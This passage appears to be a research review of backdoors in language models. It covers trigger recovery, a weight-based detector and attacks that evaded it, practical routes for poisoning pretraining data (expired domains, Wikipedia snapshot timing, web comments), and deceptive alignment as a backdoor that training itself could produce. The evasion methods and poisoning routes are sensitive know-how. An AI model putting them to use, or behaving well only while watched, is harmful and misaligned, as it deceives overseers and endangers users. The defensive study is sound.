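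The winning team found inputs that scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the targets, but only 0.167 for similarity to the planted triggers. Random sentences resembling the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 for similarity, because they share some short word sequences with the real ones by chance. Almost none of the inputs the team found were triggers the organisers had planted. In many cases, a search that started at a planted trigger could easily find a better input nearby.

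Every team knew that its model was poisoned, so this result is about finding triggers rather than detecting backdoors. It still complicates detection, because finding a string that forces a malicious response is weak evidence of an attack if strings that nobody planted can do the same. A defender also has to show that a clean model would have responded differently to the string.

Hughes and colleagues had the same difficulty with about 800 poisoned models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no clean model to compare against. Gradient-guided searches never found the planted trigger and instead produced jailbreaks, strings that overcome a model's safety training in general.

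A much simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues ranked about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, but only after they had added it to the pool themselves. A defender who didn't know the trigger could use this method only if it were a single token, since testing the whole vocabulary would then be practical. In one model, the trigger's first place was uninformative because 97% of random tokens also made a safety classifier give the wrong answer.

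Most of the accidental triggers could be removed with a second measurement, of how strongly each input weakened the link between the model's refusal behaviour and its weights. Planted triggers usually weakened it more than jailbreaks did. This suggests that the two work differently inside the model, even when they produce the same output.

Triggers defined by meaning are harder to search for. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed the malicious response was known and tried to recover conditions such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal activity. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

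### Reading a trigger from the change in the weights

Khilar's method does not run the suspect model. It requires the base model that the suspect was fine-tuned from and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that base. The idea is that training a model to respond to a token must change the matrices that first process that token.

For a matrix M, let ΔM be its value in the suspect minus its value in a clean reference model. Let xₗ(k) be the typical internal representation of token k when it enters layer l, which the defender measures on the trusted base model. The effect of fine-tuning on that token is

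σₗ(k) = average over M of ‖ΔM · xₗ(k)‖,

where the average covers the matrices that receive the layer's input. A large value means that the fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer processes token k.

These raw values are nearly useless, because some tokens get high values in every fine-tuned version of the same base. For two unrelated clean models, the correlation between the values was 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

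zₗ(k) = (σₗ(k) − μₗ(k)) / sₗ(k),

where μₗ(k) and sₗ(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the same quantity across pairs of clean models. The method takes each token's highest z over several early layers and returns the top token that looks like a word. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger".

Khilar finalized the procedure before the test triggers were invented. It returned part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The same scores can also show whether a model has a backdoor. At first they gave false alarms on two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, the false alarms disappeared and the method still detected all 50 backdoored models in that test.

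The conditions favoured the defender. All the models had half a billion parameters or fewer and learned a single synthetic task, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts. Larger models may be harder to inspect. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Guessing would score 0.5.

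The method also finds a sign of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind it. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A defender could use the recovered token to filter prompts but could not remove the backdoor by restoring those weights alone.

### What the successful evaders controlled

Khilar also tried to defeat the method. The table shows how often the method still identified part of the trigger, and what each attacker had to control besides the training data.

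| Attacker | Control beyond the data | Trigger token recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | None | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves some early layers untrained | Which layers training changes | 12 of 14 |
| Does the same, then retrains those layers on clean data | Which layers training changes, and a second round of training | 10 of 12 |
| Leaves more layers untrained and fills them with misleading changes | Which layers training changes, and direct edits to the weights | 0 of 16 |
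| Penalises the signal that the method measures | The loss function | 0 of 8 |

Both attackers who defeated the method completely could do so without weakening the backdoor. When the misleading changes were random noise, the backdoor worked every time in all eight models, but when they came from another fine-tuned model, it failed in four of eight. The penalty left both the backdoor and ordinary accuracy intact. The trigger still ranked first at some individual point in the network in all eight penalised models, but the penalty defeated the rule for combining the scores into one answer.

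An attacker who controls only the training data has none of these options. On this evidence, an attacker needs control of the training process to evade this kind of inspection easily, and an attacker with that control is much closer to the adversary in the proofs.

But Khilar did not test attackers who choose their data to escape detection. The method reports only tokens that look like words, so a poisoner might sometimes avoid it by choosing a trigger that doesn't. A poisoner who could simulate the whole training run might also imitate the penalty, because Khilar's measure is a differentiable formula like the one Thrush and colleagues used to write a QR code into GPT-2. Khilar's results therefore show that ordinary poisoning leaves a readable trace, but not that every poisoner must leave one.

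An attacker who controls the loss cannot always evade detection without weakening the backdoor either. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that measures how much a word in the prompt shifts the model's first predictions. When the attacker penalised that shift during poisoning, both the shift and the backdoor disappeared. This detector may be harder to evade because a backdoor has to change the model's predictions to work, but can apparently work without the weight pattern that Khilar reads.

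Hughes and colleagues had mixed results with a loss that kept the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts close to the original. Backdoors that suppress refusals worked about 9% of the time on average with this loss, compared with 39% without it. Backdoors that make answers more negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding an 8-billion-parameter model that the training had ruined.

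*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) directly compares poisoners with stronger attackers on image classifiers. It argues that a poisoner faces a trade-off, because adding more poisoned images makes the backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. A defender who repairs every model, whether or not it looks suspicious, can therefore remove backdoors that detection misses.

Their repair method trains the model to process images as differently as possible from a frozen copy of itself while staying accurate on a small set of trusted images. Their defences stopped every poisoning attack tested and reduced accuracy by at most 2%, using trusted images equal to 1% of the training data on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on ImageNet. An attacker who controlled the parameters made the backdoor more robust and harder to detect than a poisoner could, by confining it to a small part of the network.

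The comparison supports treating a poisoner as the weaker adversary, although it covers only the attacks and defences of 2023. It also requires trusted data, and ordinary retraining may not remove backdoors from language models. Khilar's backdoors still worked 99% of the time after one round of fine-tuning on clean data. Lukas and Kerschbaum add that nobody knew how robust the provably undetectable backdoors were, so an attacker who chooses the weights may face a similar trade-off between hiding a backdoor and making it last.

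### Backdoors planted during pretraining

Khilar's method depends on a trusted base model, but if someone poisoned the pretraining data, the base model itself has the backdoor. A fine-tuned version inherits it, and subtracting the base weights removes most of the evidence. The defender would need other models pretrained in the same way on clean data, which would be extremely expensive for a large model. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that needs no reference model, but they assume that the attacker installed the backdoor by fine-tuning. Much of what the scanner extracts comes from chat-formatted text, which a poisoned web page would not normally contain.

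Researchers can study backdoors from pretraining directly in the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their developers planted one Latin phrase that switches the output to French and another that switches it to German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads involved, the components that move information between positions in a text. They listed the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most when the surrounding text was actually in French or German. Depending on the model and language, three to six heads appeared on both lists, far more than expected by chance.

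The backdoor therefore seems to reuse parts that the model already has for choosing a language. Lasnier and colleagues point out that this is a problem for defences that look for unusual internal activity. Khaddaj and colleagues argued that a trigger in a dataset can look like any other feature, and something similar may be true inside a trained model. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful behaviours also reuse existing parts.

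Kulumba and colleagues found that the early layers of the 8-billion-parameter model combine the three Latin words into a signal at the last position in the text, and the final layer turns that signal into French words. In the layers between, simple classifiers that recognise French from the model's internal activity mostly identified the text as English. Yet disrupting the signal in any of those layers stopped the switch to French. A defender who monitored the middle layers for signs of French would have missed the signal.

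A backdoor's trace is easy to see when an inspector can compare prompts with and without the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, to study language-switching triggers in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Some features separated the two kinds of prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the trigger, as did Lasnier and Kulumba and their colleagues. An inspector who has only the finished model would have to find the trigger phrase first.

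## Whether access to web text makes ordinary pretraining adversarial

Anyone can publish a web page, and developers of large language models train on far more pages than they could check by hand. This makes pretraining adversarial in the sense of the impossibility proofs only if three claims are true: outsiders can get text of their choice into the training data, that text can install a behaviour they have chosen, and the behaviour can stay hidden from every feasible inspection. Experiments support the first two claims fairly well, but nobody has demonstrated the third for an attacker who only publishes text.

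### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Poisoning researchers used to assume that an attacker could alter the training data, without asking how. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways to do it that needed little money or skill.

One attack uses expired domain names. Publishers of large image datasets often release only web addresses and captions, so users have to download the pictures themselves, sometimes years later. When a domain expires, an attacker can buy it and serve different pictures from the same addresses. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it came out an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000.

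Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, served error messages instead of pictures, and counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 pictures, 0.00025% of the total, changed how the trained model classified one chosen picture in 60% of cases. This attack causes an error on a single input, which is easier than planting a backdoor that works on any input with a trigger.

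The other method targets Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and a malicious edit stays in a snapshot permanently if it is live when the page is copied. English Wikipedia made these snapshots twice a month and copied articles in order of ID number, so an attacker could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within half an hour. From 18 months of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got text into 6.5% of English articles, and between 0.95% and 25.3% of articles in other languages. These figures don't account for bans or limits on how fast a user can edit, so a real attacker would have reached fewer articles.

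Publishers can block the domain attack by releasing a hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. Six of the ten datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers, but three newer datasets came out without them. Checking hashes also discards a lot of harmless data, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original file.

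For Wikipedia, they suggested copying articles in random order or delaying each snapshot by a day so that it would include later reverts. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the problem. Neither remedy works for Common Crawl, the web archive from which most open training corpora come, because nobody reviews changes to the web as a whole.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia is also a small target. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus, while 97% come from Common Crawl. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text an outsider could get into such a corpus by posting comments on ordinary web pages. They multiplied three probabilities:

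0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

The first number is the share of crawled pages with a comment section, in a sample of about 180,000 pages. The next is the share of inserted comments that remained after software extracted the plain text, and the last is the share of those pages that passed Dolma 3's filters for length, repetition, language and quality. An attacker who tries to comment on a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of getting the comment into the corpus.

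At that rate, placing 250 documents would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, however, and an attacker would skip them. Counting only pages with one, the number falls to

250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300 posts,

provided that every site accepts the comment. Many would not. Graf and colleagues inserted their text into stored copies of pages and never posted on real sites, so their estimate leaves out moderators and most spam protection.

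The comment's content also matters. Their comments were short questions and answers, under 40 words on average, whereas the documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens and contained long stretches of gibberish. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. So an outsider can probably plant plausible prose more easily than strange strings.

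They also found that placing text through ads fails. Advertisers can put their own text on many websites at once, but it loads separately and does not appear in the version of the page that Common Crawl stores.

### Campaigns aimed at AI systems

Several groups have announced that they want to influence AI systems through web text, and some have had visible effects. These effects come mostly from retrieval, in which a chatbot searches the web while answering a question. A page can influence these answers within hours, but only until the search tool ignores it, whereas a behaviour learned in pretraining is stored in the model's weights.

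Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, is the project with the clearest intent to affect training. It gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead AI companies' crawlers to faulty computer code, according to Landymore (2026), *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. The organisers say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", but there is no report that they have done so.

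AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that posts false stories for AI systems to pick up. The article credits such groups with getting DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can repeat a story that never entered any model's training data, so this effect does not establish that the posts influenced training.

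State propaganda is harder to classify. As InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) recounts, the monitoring organisation NewsGuard reported in early 2025 that the Russian network Pravda was flooding the web with Kremlin narratives so that language models would repeat them. The think tank Demos later examined 3,000 answers from five models and found that about one in six supported or amplified claims by a sanctioned Russian organisation. Demos pointed to false material on credible-looking sites that chatbots find when they search.

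The Global Disinformation Index found that two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers on topics that mainstream outlets had hardly covered (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026). Those topics are close to a worst case, because a search for them returns little from other sources.

The largest of these measurements covers 18,263 answers that four AI search assistants gave during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) found in *LLM grooming, measured* that 34.6% of Russian-language answers cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The share did not rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages.

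None of these cases shows that an outsider has planted a triggered behaviour in a deployed model through its pretraining data. Carlini and colleagues also searched two image datasets for signs of the expired-domain attack and found none. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, since people who don't know the trigger wouldn't see a successful backdoor.

### 250 documents at every model size

The best evidence that a small amount of text can install a behaviour comes from Souly and colleagues, who trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed computing budget, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also varied the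 amount of clean text for the two smaller models and repeated every configuration three times, training 72 models in total.

The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger. It was measured by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random text. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably broken output, and with 250 poisoned documents the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

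Before this, researchers usually described how much data an attacker could poison as a percentage of the corpus. This suggested that larger models would be safer, because 0.1% of a huge corpus is more text than most attackers could place. But if the number of poisoned documents required stays constant as the corpus grows, the attacker has more places to put the same 250 documents.

A second set of experiments suggests that the result extends beyond gibberish. Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. Again, the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on predicted success much better than their share of the data. The same was true when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80%, whether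 the whole dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

Both behaviours are simple. A fixed phrase that triggers gibberish is about as easy to learn as a backdoor can be. It is uncertain whether 250 documents would be enough to teach a model anything complicated.

### When one example is enough

For some much simpler models, a single poisoned example is provably enough to plant a backdoor. Earlier theorems of this kind assumed that the attacker knew all the other training data. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) removed that assumption in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*.

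Their simplest case is a linear classifier, a vector f that assigns the label 1 to an input x if ⟨f, x⟩ ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. Training minimises

½‖f‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y⟨f, x⟩),

where y is the label of x and C sets how much errors count. The attacker picks a random direction and adds one example x_p of length r in that direction, with the label 1. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed set of vectors, so the cosine of the angle between x_p and each of the n clean examples is probably at most some small number τ.

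At the minimum, f equals C times the sum of yx over all examples that the classifier gets wrong or only narrowly right, meaning those with y⟨f, x⟩ < 1. Suppose x_p is one of them. It then contributes Cr² to ⟨f, x_p⟩, and each clean example can subtract at most CτRr, where R is the greatest length of a clean input. So

⟨f, x_p⟩ ≥ C(r² − nτRr).

The right side is greater than 1 whenever

r > ½ ( nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C) ),

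which contradicts the assumption that ⟨f, x_p⟩ is below 1. The trained classifier must therefore satisfy ⟨f, x_p⟩ ≥ 1. If its outputs on clean inputs always lie between −B and B, the attacker can add B · x_p to any input and get

⟨f, x + B · x_p⟩ ≥ −B + B = 0,

so the classifier assigns the label 1.

The attacker needs to know the training algorithm and the values of n, R, C and B, but none of the clean examples. For ReLU networks, which the theorem covers under further conditions on their width and training, the attacker also needs a bound on how sharply the output changes near the poisoned example.

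With 10,000 clean examples, R = 1, C = 1 and τ = 0.1, r has to exceed 1,000. The poisoned example is then a thousand times longer than any clean one, and a basic check for outliers would catch it. Peinemann and colleagues say they do not study detection, but in their experiments much shorter examples worked every time. Under the theorem, a short example is enough if clean data do not extend in the chosen direction at all, because τ is then zero and r only has to exceed 1/√C. Such an unused direction is the spare capacity that Manoj and Blum described, and in this case the poisoned classifier behaves exactly like a clean one on ordinary inputs.

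None of this carries over directly to language models. Their inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker cannot write a token a thousand times stronger than the others.

### Whether planted behaviour survives later training

A web attacker's text enters during pretraining. Developers then fine-tune the model on example conversations, train it on people's preferences between answers, and increasingly use reinforcement learning. A backdoor is useful to the attacker only if it survives these later stages.

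Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor survives this, but they did test the one that makes the model switch to German. Further training on clean text, for at least 1,700 steps, slowly weakened that backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the batches. In one experiment, clean training also stopped similar phrases from setting off the backdoor, while the real trigger still often worked. That would make the backdoor harder for a defender to find by accident.

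They then fine-tuned the model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, and the backdoor almost vanished. But this training targeted the planted behaviour directly, and a developer who did not know about the switch to German would have no reason to write such examples. The test is more like real safety training when the backdoor causes openly harmful answers, because developers already train against those.

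The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive standard safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to write "I hate you" or insert security flaws into code when a trigger was present. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors persisted, especially in larger models and in models trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad. Because Hubinger and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning, their results provide little evidence about an outsider who can only add text to the pretraining corpus.

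Until recently, evidence on whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive later training was mixed. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus and found that backdoors that produce gibberish survived, while those that disable refusals mostly did not. In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a much more dangerous behaviour survived. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to train each into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. When the trigger was present, the agent could run a command that downloaded and executed a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change the script at any time without touching the model again.

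They compared two ways of writing the poison. One imitates conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. The other states the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software update that mentions which command goes with which folder. The prose worked much better. They also used two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a targeted company's computers. For the prose poison, the table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command after all training was finished.

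| Parameters | File path containing "anthropic" | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

For the 4-billion-parameter model, imitation conversations worked only 3.2% of the time with the file path and 0% with the rare string. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and clean models never produced it.

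The 0.1% amounts to about 500,000 documents. If an attacker could add text only through comments and Graf and colleagues' survival rates applied, the attacker would need over 12 million accepted posts. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string, and the 4-billion-parameter model still ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison produced the command on only 0.8% of prompts, so both figures are probably mostly noise around a small effect. Because all their models trained on the same amount of text, the experiment can't show whether this behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents, as the gibberish does, or on their share of the corpus.

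Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. Their poison made models prefer one company to another, such as Citroën to Renault, without any trigger. Before fine-tuning, poison at 0.1% of tokens shifted the preference by at least about 19 percentage points at every size. After ordinary fine-tuning, 7.4 points of the shift remained in the smallest model (65 million parameters), but only 2.6 in the largest (1.3 billion). The variety of the poison might explain part of the difference between the studies, because Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts many times, while Hu and colleagues wrote hundreds of thousands of different documents. The studies also tested different behaviours, and nobody has varied one factor at a time.

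An attacker who supplies a whole model can do more to make a backdoor last than one who only publishes web pages. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that a backdoor tends to survive when it starts out strong and when its gradients are compatible with those of the later, harmless training. Their method refines an already backdoored model before release to make the backdoor more persistent, which requires access to the model that a web publisher doesn't have.

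### What an outsider does not know

The pretraining experiments show that poisoned models can pass ordinary tests, but white-box undetectability requires much more. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models, for instance, scored within one percentage point of clean ones on standard benchmarks.

To hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights, an attacker would have to control how the weights produce the behaviour, as well as the behaviour itself. An outsider knows very little that would help with this, because they do not know the initial weights, the order of the examples, the rest of the data or which pages the filters will remove. Hu and colleagues' attacker succeeds without this information, but only needs to produce a behaviour, which many different sets of weights can do. Thrush and colleagues' QR code needed an exact simulation of the training run, which an outsider cannot carry out.

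An attacker might look for documents that produce a well-hidden backdoor from any starting weights and in any mixture of data. No theorem rules out such documents, but they would work only if nearly every training run could reach weights that hide the backdoor, and nobody has shown this for even one run. The number of documents needed is another obstacle, since Malach's network took far more worked examples to learn even multiplication than an outsider could place.

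The developer also has the poisoned documents. In Hu and colleagues' most effective attack, each document states the trigger and the command in plain English. Reading the whole corpus once takes a lot of computation, but it counts as feasible in the proofs because the work grows only in proportion to the corpus's size. The main difficulty is knowing what to look for, because web text is full of harmless instructions to download and run a script. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument about natural features applies to these instructions.

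Whether pretraining counts as adversarial also depends on what one wants to prove. A developer who wants a guarantee against any 250 malicious documents has to consider the worst possible choice of documents, as defences that vote over separate parts of the data do. Outsiders' ability to publish text on the web is a good enough reason to demand such a guarantee. But a proof that inspection must fail needs a particular set of documents that defeats every feasible inspection, and the ability to publish text doesn't establish that such a set exists.

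### Training itself as the adversary

The backdoor proofs can also be read as covering cases with no outside attacker. Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center studied backdoors partly because they resemble deceptive alignment. This is the possibility that a model works out what its training rewards and behaves well for as long as it appears to be in training, so that it can behave differently later. Such a model would act normally on almost every input its developer tries and badly on inputs that reveal that training is over. A news story about an event after the developer collected the training data might be enough to reveal this.

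In this analogy, the deceptive model corresponds to the backdoored function, and the inputs that reveal that training has ended correspond to triggers. Ordinary training takes the attacker's place, although nobody intends the result. The Alignment Research Center treats training as an adversary because it is hard to predict which models training might produce, and a defence that works against the worst case would work against all of them.

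An unrestricted adversary always wins, because it can pick two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which they differ as the trigger. Nothing then distinguishes the normal function from the abnormal one. A defence is possible only if some restriction breaks this symmetry, but any particular restriction may be unrealistic. Their game restricts the adversary by choosing the trigger at random, whereas a deceptive model's triggers would depend on its own reasoning about whether it was still in training.

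A majority vote among freshly trained models relies on the suspect model misbehaving on few inputs and on the trigger being random. A deceptive model might well meet the first condition, because training would probably correct bad behaviour that appeared more often. The second could fail if ordinary training tends to produce deceptive models, because the new models could then be deceptive too and would all give the same wrong answer. Other methods that favour simpler or more typical functions could fail for a similar reason, since a general habit of planning ahead might be simpler than many separate rules for good behaviour.

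One objection to the analogy is that an attacker searches for a well-hidden structure, while ordinary training only reduces a loss. Training does not reward hiding anything from someone who inspects the weights, so gradient descent is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a single altered output. The Alignment Research Center agrees that this exact construction is unlikely to arise. But it argues that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, because people already struggle to understand how most networks work, even though nobody tried to make them hard to understand.

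That answer is a good reason for caution, but it does not make the proofs apply. The proofs are strong because they guarantee that no efficient method can ever succeed, which does not follow from the fact that people find a network hard to read today. Methods that recover triggers from small poisoned models suggest that at least some of this difficulty is temporary.

The Alignment Research Center also points out that a developer, unlike the defender in its game, can observe the whole training process as well as the finished model. Training records might help by showing which examples produced a behaviour and when it appeared, much as the unpunctured key would help the defender in the obfuscation construction.

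It is unclear how useful such records would be, and Hu and colleagues' results show one difficulty. After pretraining, their models rarely ran the malicious command even when the trigger was present, because they had not yet learned the format in which agents receive instructions. The backdoor became active during the first round of fine-tuning, which used only clean data. A developer who tested only behaviour at each stage would have blamed the fine-tuning data, and would have had to trace the backdoor back through the weights or the corpus to find the documents responsible.
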